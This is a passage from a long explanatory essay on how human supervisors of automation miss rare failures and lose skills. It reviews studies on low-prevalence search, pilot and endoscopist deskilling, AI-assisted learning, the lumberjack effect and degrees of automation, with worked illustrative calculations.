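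Requiring stronger evidence before reporting a target is partly sensible, since most suspicious-looking objects are not targets when targets are rare. It also reduces false alarms. In Fleck and Mitroff's uncorrected searches, the share of target-free images in which people reported a target fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as targets became rarer. In a supervised system, a false alarm would mean that the supervisor overrides a machine that was right. Counting only the extra misses therefore overstates the harm.

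The meta-analysis also gives reasons to think that laboratory studies overstate the effect. The effect was larger when people were told after every search whether they had been right, and supervisors at work seldom get such feedback. In Song and Wolfe's experiment on spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with this feedback. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which is a possible sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

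Professionals may also show the effect, but the evidence is mixed. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professional searchers, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 study of planting artificial targets as a remedy, cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. But Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers of medical images detected disease. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an x-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, whereas their own participants took less than 3 seconds per search. If accuracy in Gur's study meant the ability to tell diseased images from healthy ones, the result also agrees with the meta-analysis, which found no change in sensitivity.

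*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports another null result. Even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, although the experiment was similar to one in which Wolfe and colleagues had found the effect. The task may have been too easy to reveal it, since people made few errors overall.

Radiology also differs from watching an autopilot in how long the signal lasts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that signals in vigilance experiments appear only briefly, while a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. Supervisors can face either situation. They can reread a document, but a warning light or a sudden swerve may be over before they look up.

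### A case where total misses may have risen

One data set comes close to showing more total misses when items are rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used results from *Airport Scanner*, a mobile game in which players search x-rayed bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The miss rate was about nine times as high for the rarer items (73% versus 8%).

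Players missed more rare items than common ones in total only if the common items appeared less than nine times as often. For example, if common items typically appeared in 1% of bags and rare ones in 0.15%, a ratio of just under seven, players would miss 8 common items and 11 rare ones per 10,000 bags. But if the typical frequencies were 2% and 0.1%, a ratio of 20, they would miss 16 common items and 7 rare ones.

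Detection fell roughly in line with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each halving of the frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. This makes it more likely that total misses rise over part of the range as an item becomes rarer. Suppose an item appears in 2% of bags, players miss 8% of its appearances, and each halving raises the miss rate by 15 points. When the item becomes half as common, the miss rate almost triples, from 8% to 23%, so total misses go up by more than 40%. Another halving raises the miss rate to 38%, which is less than double 23%, so total misses start to fall.

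This would be a valley that begins where people are still good at the task. But the 15 points are an assumption, and a logarithmic curve may fit badly as detection approaches its limit of 100%. The game also compared different items. Some of the rare ones may have been harder to recognise, and players could neglect them while finding the common ones.

The closest parallel in automation is a machine that fails in many different ways, each rare. A supervisor may see failures every week and still have almost no experience with a particular kind of failure. Stephen Mitroff, one of the game researchers, makes a similar point about mammograms. Perhaps one in a hundred shows cancer, but any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer.

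### Checking an AI's work

People who review AI output also have to find occasional errors in mostly correct material. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review the messages. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors and did about as badly with omissions as with factual errors.

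This miss rate is so high that it leaves little room for a valley. If physicians already miss two thirds of the errors, their miss rate can rise by at most half. An AI that made half as many errors would lead to fewer wrong messages even if the physicians stopped reading altogether. We can't calculate an elasticity from this study, because that would require results from the same reviewers at several error rates.

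*Counting the Bandages* (2026) did vary the error rate, but its reviewers were AI models. A Claude model checked figures that another AI had extracted from company accounts, and it could look up one line of the original at a time. The researchers told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. When they also told it the true error rate, it checked more at higher rates, though not in the way their theory predicted. On drafts with a planted error, it caught 32% of errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all with nine.

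In theory, these numbers are enough to produce a valley in accuracy without boredom or misplaced trust. Suppose an ideal reviewer can choose zero, one, three or nine lookups and wants to minimise the total loss, meaning review time plus the harm from errors, both measured in minutes. If 6% of drafts contain an error, the best choice is nine lookups, and no errors get through. If the AI improves so that only 5% contain one, the best choice is a single lookup, and 3.4% of drafts go out wrong. The average loss per draft still falls, from 27 minutes to about 23, because the time saved on review outweighs the harm from the extra errors. The valley therefore disappears if we count the reviewer's time as well as the errors.

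### What a short experiment cannot show

None of these experiments clearly shows total misses rising as failures become rarer. But most of them could not have detected the valley that Arbital describes, because it requires an alert driver who misses fewer than 1% of failures. Searchers in these experiments missed 4% to 10% of even the common targets.

Failures that happen once in several years are also far outside the range that researchers have tested. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of searches, and few went below 1%. Fleck and Mitroff's participants needed about 80 minutes for 1,400 searches. At that pace, showing one person 20 targets would take 19 hours if 1 search in 1,000 contained a target. At 1 in 100,000, it would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

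Researchers can avoid this by giving each of many people a single failure, but half an hour without a failure is not much like five years without one. People in an experiment expect something to happen, and Parasuraman's participants knew that the automation was not completely reliable. Pilots may know this about their automation too, but Wickens notes that people learn more robustly from experience than from description, so years of flying without a failure could outweigh what they were told. In this respect, laboratory experiments probably underestimate complacency.

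Laboratory experiments may overestimate how often people miss rare failures, because mistakes in a laboratory have such minor consequences. When both the computer and the participant missed a gauge malfunction in Parasuraman's simulator, the gauge went back to normal after ten seconds. Drivers have a much stronger reason to pay attention, because they could die in a crash.

These experiments also required people to do little more than notice the failure. In the gauge task, pressing the right key made the repair, and in the search task, people only had to say whether they saw a target. A detection experiment can therefore show a stable miss rate even while people are losing the ability to repair the failures they notice.

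## Can people still take over after years of relying on the machine?

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to do the machine's work. A pilot who used to fly by hand may have lost that skill, and one who started when autopilots already did most of the flying may never have learned it. These two forms of deskilling happen at different speeds, and we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

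### Why the trouble might arrive late

In a 2013 essay on his blog Macroresilience, Parameswaran predicts that an automated system becomes fragile when its first supervisors are replaced by people who never did the routine work. The first supervisors learned the job by doing it, and their experience initially protects the system. A derivatives trader who spent years with simple pricing models, for example, can usually sense when a complex one is malfunctioning. Such experts are often the keenest to automate parts of their own work. Employers could train newcomers on the older system, but Parameswaran thinks that in fields like trading and combat, most learning happens on the job. When the newcomers mishandle a failure, managers blame human error and automate further.

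A calculation with invented numbers shows how long the delay could be. Suppose that careers last 30 years and retirements are evenly spread. Veterans miss 10% of the machine's failures, and people who have only ever supervised miss 40%. An upgrade cuts the failure rate to a third of its old level, and newcomers then learn only to supervise. The average miss rate rises by one percentage point a year, so total misses stay below their old level for 20 years. After 30 years, when the last veteran has left, they are a third above it. A comparison of the five years before and after the upgrade would make it look like a success. If engineers cut the failure rate to a third again within the first 20 years, total misses would never return to their old level, so the argument is strongest for machines that stop improving.

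Supervisors have little chance to learn from rare failures by experiencing them. Suppose a failure occurs at random, on average once in 100,000 flight hours, and a pilot flies 24,000 hours in a career. The pilot can expect 0.24 such failures, so the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−0.24), or 21%. Only about one pilot in 40 meets the failure at least twice and can use what they learned the first time. If the failure becomes ten times rarer, only about one pilot in 42 ever meets it.

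In a comment on the essay, Steve Waldman asked whether one person could supervise many machines, such as 50 drones. At the same failure rate, this person would face 12 failures in a career. Parameswaran replied that this might work if the drones alerted the person when they needed help, but that there is probably a limit to how many drones one person can actively watch.

### What experienced pilots keep

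The first step of the argument depends on veterans retaining what they learned. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at cognitive tasks such as remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

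Casner and colleagues tested whether years of automated flying have a similar effect. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator. In their early training, all 16 had practised extensively without an autopilot or a flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer), but only two still did so even occasionally.

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. With these aids off, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots during the arrival, compared with 8% when the autopilot was flying, a difference that could be due to chance. They went off course once in 48 opportunities.

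The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by at least two nautical miles, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. None of them kept in practice with this older method of navigation.

The researchers also disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, then made some instruments fail. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't deal with it. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 let the aircraft get close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and eight set it off at least four times.

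It is harder to tell how much skill these pilots had lost, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Even a well-practised crew might fail to handle an aircraft with no reliable airspeed reading. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), which fits the idea that people keep these skills by following what the automation does. But less able pilots might also be less attentive, and the sample was small.

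Other researchers have found a greater decline in hand-flying itself. In 2010, Ebbatson and colleagues compared airline pilots' manual flying with their recent experience and found some loss of skill. In 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann also linked automation to weaker manual skills.

If Casner and colleagues are right, systems could become fragile sooner than Parameswaran expected. He counted on the first generation to handle the unusual cases, but those cases require diagnosing problems and keeping track of the situation, and these skills seem to fade within a single career. We also can't assume that the next generation will fly as well by hand. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings depend on pilots having mastered the skill, and might not hold if training changes.

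### Doctors who switch the AI off

A study of colonoscopy has the earlier measurements that the study of pilots lacked. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres. About half took place in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the rest in the three months after, when the doctors used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma in 28.4% of unaided procedures before the change and 22.4% after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

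The patients and the workload changed as well. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or because their new patients had fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but didn't know how long each inspection took. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, though this gap could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload would explain why both rates were lower. The number of advanced adenomas found per 1,000 colonoscopies barely changed, from 62 to 63.

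In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) therefore treats the result as a signal from a single before-and-after study. Budzyń and colleagues also called their own work "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to letters that included *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025).

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured the percentage of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

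| Study | Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, which excludes the 31% fall estimated in Poland. But the study had no control group, and the inexperienced doctors reached the last phase almost two years after they started, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling.

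The studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline disappears once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible because doctors with an average of 27 years' experience seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may instead have searched less carefully. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes moved less over the image when they used AI.

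But a temporary decline can do harm in an emergency. When a machine fails without warning, the person who takes over has just been relying on it and has no time to readjust. The Polish study is closer to this situation than the Norwegian one, although its doctors knew in advance when they would be working alone.

### Learning with the machine already there

Most of these doctors and pilots were already skilled. For people who are still learning, randomised experiments with AI have produced conflicting results. In a trial that Anthropic reported in January 2026, 52 mostly junior programmers completed a task using a code library that was new to them. On a quiz shortly afterwards, those who had used an AI assistant scored 50% and those without one scored 67%. The gap was largest in debugging, which people need to repair an AI's code. The programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes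 faster, but that difference could be due to chance. Those without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suspects that they learned by fixing them.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes randomly gave some students access to AI during a study session. On a later test without AI, these students scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than those who had studied without it, and a smaller advantage remained after a week. The session raised the scores of students without AI by about one standard deviation. Excluding students who broke the rules during the first test reduced the AI group's advantage but did not eliminate it.

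How people used the AI may partly explain the conflicting results. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, the students who gained most in Contractor and Reyes's trial had asked for explanations, while those who had the AI write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. In Anthropic's trial, the seven programmers who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who delegated all the coding averaged 39%. But these groups were small. People also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway.

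Some effects appear too quickly to be a loss of skill. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading problems, about half of them with AI help that the researchers later took away. On the final three problems, the people who had lost their AI solved 76%, while those who never had it solved 89%. The people who had lost their AI also skipped more problems, so they apparently did worse partly because they gave up sooner.

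Someone who didn't do the work may also know less about its current state. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI finished one task in about half the time taken by students without it. Immediately after the session, 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of those without. A programmer who has to repair a program needs to know what is in it, even though remembering a line isn't a skill in itself.

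Results outside the laboratory are also mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of elite contests. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

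None of this research follows people through a career spent mainly supervising a machine, so the generational step of Parameswaran's argument remains largely untested. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) formally models a similar process. In the model, novices do routine tasks for experts and pick up their unwritten knowledge by working alongside them. Automating some of these tasks raises output at once, but the best experts then need fewer novices. Some novices go to work for weaker experts instead and learn less, so output grows more slowly afterwards, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same.

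Unlike in Parameswaran's mechanism, novices in Ide's main model still get practice, and only their teachers change. The model also predicts slower progress rather than a collapse in competence. But if automation saves the best experts enough supervision time, they can take on more novices, and knowledge spreads faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the pessimistic case better, but concedes there is little direct evidence on where the displaced novices go.

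### Going back to manual work

Parameswaran calls the change "almost impossible to reverse", because people who have never used the older tools would do even worse with them. His 2011 essay on Macroresilience compares two aircraft designs. Boeing let pilots override its flight software's limits, while Airbus built in some that pilots cannot fully override. An expert may do better in the Boeing, but a novice almost certainly does better in the Airbus. As pilots lose expertise, the case for stricter automation gets stronger.

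People can return to manual work, but they may make more errors while they relearn it. Suppose that a machine whose supervisors have lost their manual skills gets 1% of cases wrong. Experts working by hand would get 0.5% wrong, but beginners would get 5% wrong and need two years to become experts. If the firm returned to manual work, its error rate would be four percentage points higher for two years and half a point lower after that. The firm would need another 16 years to make up for the extra errors, and longer if experts left and beginners replaced them. A manager could reasonably refuse to switch even though manual work would eventually be more accurate. Practice in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm, would reduce the errors made during the switch.

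Staff at at least one company have taken back work that software had done for years. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish company with almost 1,000 employees that had used specialised software to account for its fixed assets for over a decade. In 2015 it switched to a general accounting system, and its accountants had to do much of this work by hand. They had lost some of their expertise, had to relearn complex tasks and thought mistakes were likely, but they found ways to cope and the company recovered.

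The case counts against a strict version of the irreversibility claim. But the accountants were relearning work, which is easier than learning it for the first time, and there is usually time to correct an accounting mistake. The evidence comes from 18 interviews, which don't measure how many more errors the firm made.

Workers and managers may also fail to notice the loss of skill while the software works, according to Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). Even afterwards, the accounting manager in their research considered the automation highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught the team off guard, Rinta-Kahila reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024). Good results with AI can also be misleading. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better on logic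 puzzles with AI than they later did without it.

### Skills that people no longer need

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. van de Sande and colleagues describe some of the change in colonoscopy as "skill reallocation". If an AI reliably spots polyps, the doctor can give more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about each polyp. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots, and consider it safe as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

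Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that people have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation. Losing these skills becomes a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. For example, the law can hold accountants responsible for tax reports even if software did the calculations.

Whether a skill is worth keeping also depends on how often people will need it and what happens if they can't use it. Suppose a pilot flies 800 hours a year for 30 years, and practises for ten hours a year to prepare for a failure that happens once in 100,000 flight hours. That is 300 hours of practice for an expected 0.24 failures, or 1,250 hours per failure. That much practice is reasonable when hundreds of lives depend on the pilot, but not for an office worker whose software can wait a day for repair.

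## Does automating more of a task make its failures worse?

How much practice a supervisor gets depends partly on how much of the task the machine does, which designers can choose separately from the machine's reliability. A doctor whose system only suggests a diagnosis still chooses treatments every day, while one whose system also prescribes has little to do until it fails. If lost practice and attention are the problem, doctors will probably handle the second system's failures worse, even if both systems fail equally often.

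### Four stages of a task

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver the drug through a pump. The machine can also do more or less of the work within each stage. When choosing an action, for example, it might list several options, pick one but let the doctor veto it, or decide alone.

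The degree of automation combines the two scales. It goes up when a machine takes over later stages, does more within a stage, or both. This measure ranks systems but has no units, so nobody can say that one system is twice as automated as another. Some pairs of systems can't be ranked, such as one that makes the whole diagnosis by itself and one that helps a little with both diagnosis and treatment.

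More automation is expected to make a human and machine together perform better while the machine works and worse when it fails. Wickens and colleagues named this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. According to slides on NASA's website, performance drops most at the first failure. The effect comes from a loss of situation awareness, due partly to complacency and automation bias, according to a 2021 presentation from the National Academies.

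### What 18 experiments found

The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments, most of them on students, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, first from least to most automated, with fully manual work at the bottom, and then from worst to best performance. They treated conditions that did not differ significantly as tied.

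The researchers then calculated *Kendall's tau*, which measures how well two rankings agree by comparing every pair of conditions. Tau is 1 if people always did better in the more automated condition, −1 if they always did worse, and 0 if they did better in as many pairs as they did worse. Ties in one ranking bring tau closer to zero. Suppose people do best with the highest of three degrees of automation and equally well with the other two. They do better with more automation in two of the three pairs and the third is tied, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

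| | Experiments | Average tau | More automation was better | No difference | More automation was worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Return to manual control | 9 | −0.337 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Return to manual control is a measure of how well people did the task by hand after the automation failed completely. Only half of the experiments measured this, and their results ranged from −1 to 0.33. The average was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.69 to 0.02. The benefit for routine performance is much more certain.

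Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If more automation makes people a second slower to recover in one experiment and a minute slower in another, both experiments get the same score if both differences are significant. Small experiments tend to score zero whether or not there is a real effect. Because manual work counted as the lowest degree of automation, some of the correlation may come from the difference between having some automation and having none.

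Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the drawbacks of automation appear mainly once machines choose actions rather than only analyse information, which is the most useful finding for designers. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of machine, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return to manual control. They suggest that people stay aware of the situation by making the choices themselves.

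This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence behind the −0.90. Judging by the published results, only two of the six experiments measured return to manual control, and teams that included Onnasch and Manzey ran both. The remaining seven experiments average only −0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues also found no optimum at a medium degree of automation. Each increase seemed to bring some benefit and some additional risk, so they advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if a poor takeover would be a serious problem. The absence of an optimum casts doubt on Endsley and Kiris's 1995 suggestion that a medium degree might be best because it would help with the work while keeping people involved.

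### A test with nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that most of this evidence came from simple laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students, and some of those people were not doing their usual work. Only one of these four measured return to manual control. It tested air traffic controllers with an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft and found no significant effect. The meta-analysis therefore contained almost no evidence about how professionals handle failures.

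Jamieson and Skraaning reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. Each crew followed operating procedures by hand and with each of three degrees of computer support.

In each scenario, the crew first tested the plant's pressure relief system, and one valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to stop the leak by closing another valve. A disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown exposed the same fault again, so a crew that had not dealt with it properly could lose coolant. The scenarios differed in which valve stuck and what caused the disturbance.

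More automation did not significantly change how well or how quickly the crews handled the fault and did not reduce their workload. Their situation awareness improved, contrary to the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the experiment could not support such a strong conclusion. Their main objection was that the valve had failed while the computerised procedures kept working. More automation might well help a crew deal with a broken valve if the automation itself still works. A proper test would remove the support system or make it give wrong instructions.

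They also questioned the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether better routine results came with worse failures.

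The operators' opinions fit the lumberjack effect better. With more automation, they reported more difficulty carrying out the procedures and worse cooperation with the machine. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning have since replied that the operators may simply have been unfamiliar with the new system or disliked it.

With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They reported a statistical power of 94%, which means a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This makes a large effect on how crews handled the valve less likely, but more data of the same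 kind doesn't resolve the objection that the procedures never failed.

The other nuclear studies are inconclusive. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes an experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without making failures worse. But most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the automated procedures.

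In another of their studies, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers found 17 probable cases of operators losing track of what was happening. After experts reviewed these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. But they did not compare the plant with a less automated one, so the study can't show how the degree of automation affected the operators.

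Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of a nuclear plant's emergency procedures. With more automation, operators performed better and had a lower workload, but their situation awareness fell. In Jamieson and Skraaning's crews, situation awareness rose with more automation, though the two experiments may not have measured the same thing.

### Can anyone rank a real control room?

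Jamieson and Skraaning raise the more basic objection that the degree of automation may not be a meaningful quantity in a real workplace. They tried to calculate it for six realistic nuclear scenarios from records of what the automatic devices and operators did. They could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios by changing which devices they included and whether they counted actions or measured how long they lasted.

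Airlines have had similar trouble. Several wrote policies that ranked their cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy, according to a report for the American aviation regulator, which Jamieson and Skraaning quote. The airlines later dropped these rankings because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful.

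These examples make it harder to apply the lumberjack effect to a whole cockpit or power plant, but they matter less for a single design choice. A hospital does not have to calculate its overall score before asking whether its software should recommend a drug or only display test results.

### What counts as a failure?

The dispute over the valve led to a broader one about what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that some definitions are too narrow and others too broad. Counting only faults inside the machine excludes cases where a working autopilot receives false data from a broken sensor. But the term covers almost everything that can go wrong if it includes any misunderstanding by the operator.

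They proposed separating three kinds of problem. In an *elementary* failure, the automation loses a function, for example because its power is cut. In a *systemic* failure, the automation may work as designed but cause trouble through its connections to other equipment, for example when a faulty sensor gives it wrong readings. In a *breakdown of interaction*, the automation's design misleads the people using it, for example by hiding what mode it is in.

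By this standard, the stuck valve may qualify as an automation failure after all, because it kept the computerised procedure from going on to its next step and the crew had to solve the problem. But a procedure that stops is easier to notice than one that continues with wrong instructions, so the experiment is much less reassuring about the second kind of failure.

Fifteen commentaries followed. Endsley had accepted most of the objections from Wickens and colleagues but, unlike them, thought the valve was representative of many real failures. Endsley still defended the lumberjack effect as a claim about probabilities. On this view, more automation makes a loss of awareness more likely, and competing tasks, training or a clear display can make the effect larger or smaller, so a few null results don't refute it. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the original model made a general prediction,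 and that its defenders should show that the prediction holds in realistic settings or revise the model.

Both have a point. A tendency can be real without appearing in every control room, but the more conditions it depends on, the less a designer can predict from the degree of automation alone. Endsley also cited aircraft accidents as evidence from outside the laboratory. These show that experienced crews can lose track of what the automation is doing, but they leave out the flights on which automation helped.

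Other commentators doubted that sorting failures would solve the problem. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, warned that what people call a failure can affect whom they blame. Investigators who look for an "automation failure" may examine the technology and overlook an organisation that never tested it properly. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argued that an aircraft's automation should show the crew its current goal and when it is approaching its limits, much as Norman had in 1989. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed another classification to complement the first.

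People can respond differently to different kinds of failure. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams took reconnaissance photographs with a simulated drone. When a display failed, team members worked around it by sharing what they knew. In other cases, a confederate of the researchers posed as an AI teammate and made mistakes. The others could overcome these mistakes only by repeating their requests, and many gave up and moved on to the next target. Some thought they must be at fault, because the AI should know the task better than they did.

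Most experiments have covered only a few kinds of failure. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed research on automated driving for the 2024 exchange and found only two studies with a systemic failure. The meta-analysis had a similar gap, because its measure of return to manual control covered complete breakdowns, while it counted people's acceptance of wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness. The −0.337 is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a machine keeps working but gives the wrong answer.

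### Generative AI and untrained users

Generative AI often fails by giving wrong answers that look right. In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) point out that generative AI can take over all four stages of a task at once. For example, someone contesting a parking fine can ask a chatbot to find the rules, assess the case, choose an argument and write the letter. This is a very high degree of automation, so the lumberjack effect would predict good letters most of the time and serious trouble when the chatbot gets the law wrong.

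Pak and colleagues consider it an open question whether this prediction holds. They say researchers established the effect only in trained operators with well-defined tasks, whereas nearly a billion people now use generative AI for all kinds of work, mostly without training. The difference in training is smaller than this suggests, because most participants in the 2014 meta-analysis were students who had learned an artificial task for the experiment. But they had at least practised the task and knew what the machine was supposed to do.

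A chatbot user may never have been able to do the work by hand, in which case they have no skill to lose and "return to manual control" means little. They might still do worse with a tool that writes the whole letter than with one that only lists the relevant rules, because a finished letter gives them less reason to read the rules. Researchers could test this by planting the same legal error in a list of rules, an analysis and a finished letter, then comparing how often people notice it.

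### When is more automation worth the worse failures?

Even a strong lumberjack effect would not mean that more automation increases total loss. People spend most of their time in routine cases, where more automation usually helps. Suppose it lowers the average loss in a routine case by g and raises the average loss in a failure by k. If the machine fails in a share p of cases, total loss falls when

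(1 − p)g > pk.

Suppose a hospital can buy one of two kinds of software that fail equally often. The first only suggests diagnoses, and the second also chooses treatments. In this invented example, when doctors use the first kind, 3% of routine cases and 20% of the software's failures end badly. With the second kind, 2% of routine cases and 60% of failures end badly.

| Share of cases in which the software fails | Bad outcomes when it only diagnoses | Bad outcomes when it also chooses treatments |
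|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.17% | 2.58% |
| 5% | 3.85% | 4.90% |

At a 1% failure rate, patients do better with the more automated software, although doctors miss three times as many of its failures. Patients do worse with it at a 5% failure rate, and equally well with the more and less automated software at about 2.4%.

If a machine takes over more of the work without becoming more reliable, failures stay as common as before, so if the supervisor's miss rate triples, so does the number of missed failures. Only better routine results can make up for the extra missed failures. When a machine becomes more reliable, by contrast, failures become rarer as the supervisor gets worse at catching them, which offsets at least some of the harm.

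The answer also depends on how serious the failures are. If a bad outcome after a software failure does ten times as much harm as one in a routine case, the more automated software reduces total harm only when it fails in less than about 0.25% of cases. To choose between the more and less automated software, a hospital would need to know how often the software fails and how much the added automation changes outcomes, both in routine cases and after failures. The rank correlations in the meta-analysis don't provide this information.

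## What does the record of aviation show?

Aviation comes closest of any industry to knowing both how often its automation fails and how people cope when it does. Airlines have been adding automation to jets since the 1950s, manufacturers publish accident rates every year, and investigators study most serious crashes in detail.

### Accidents have become much rarer

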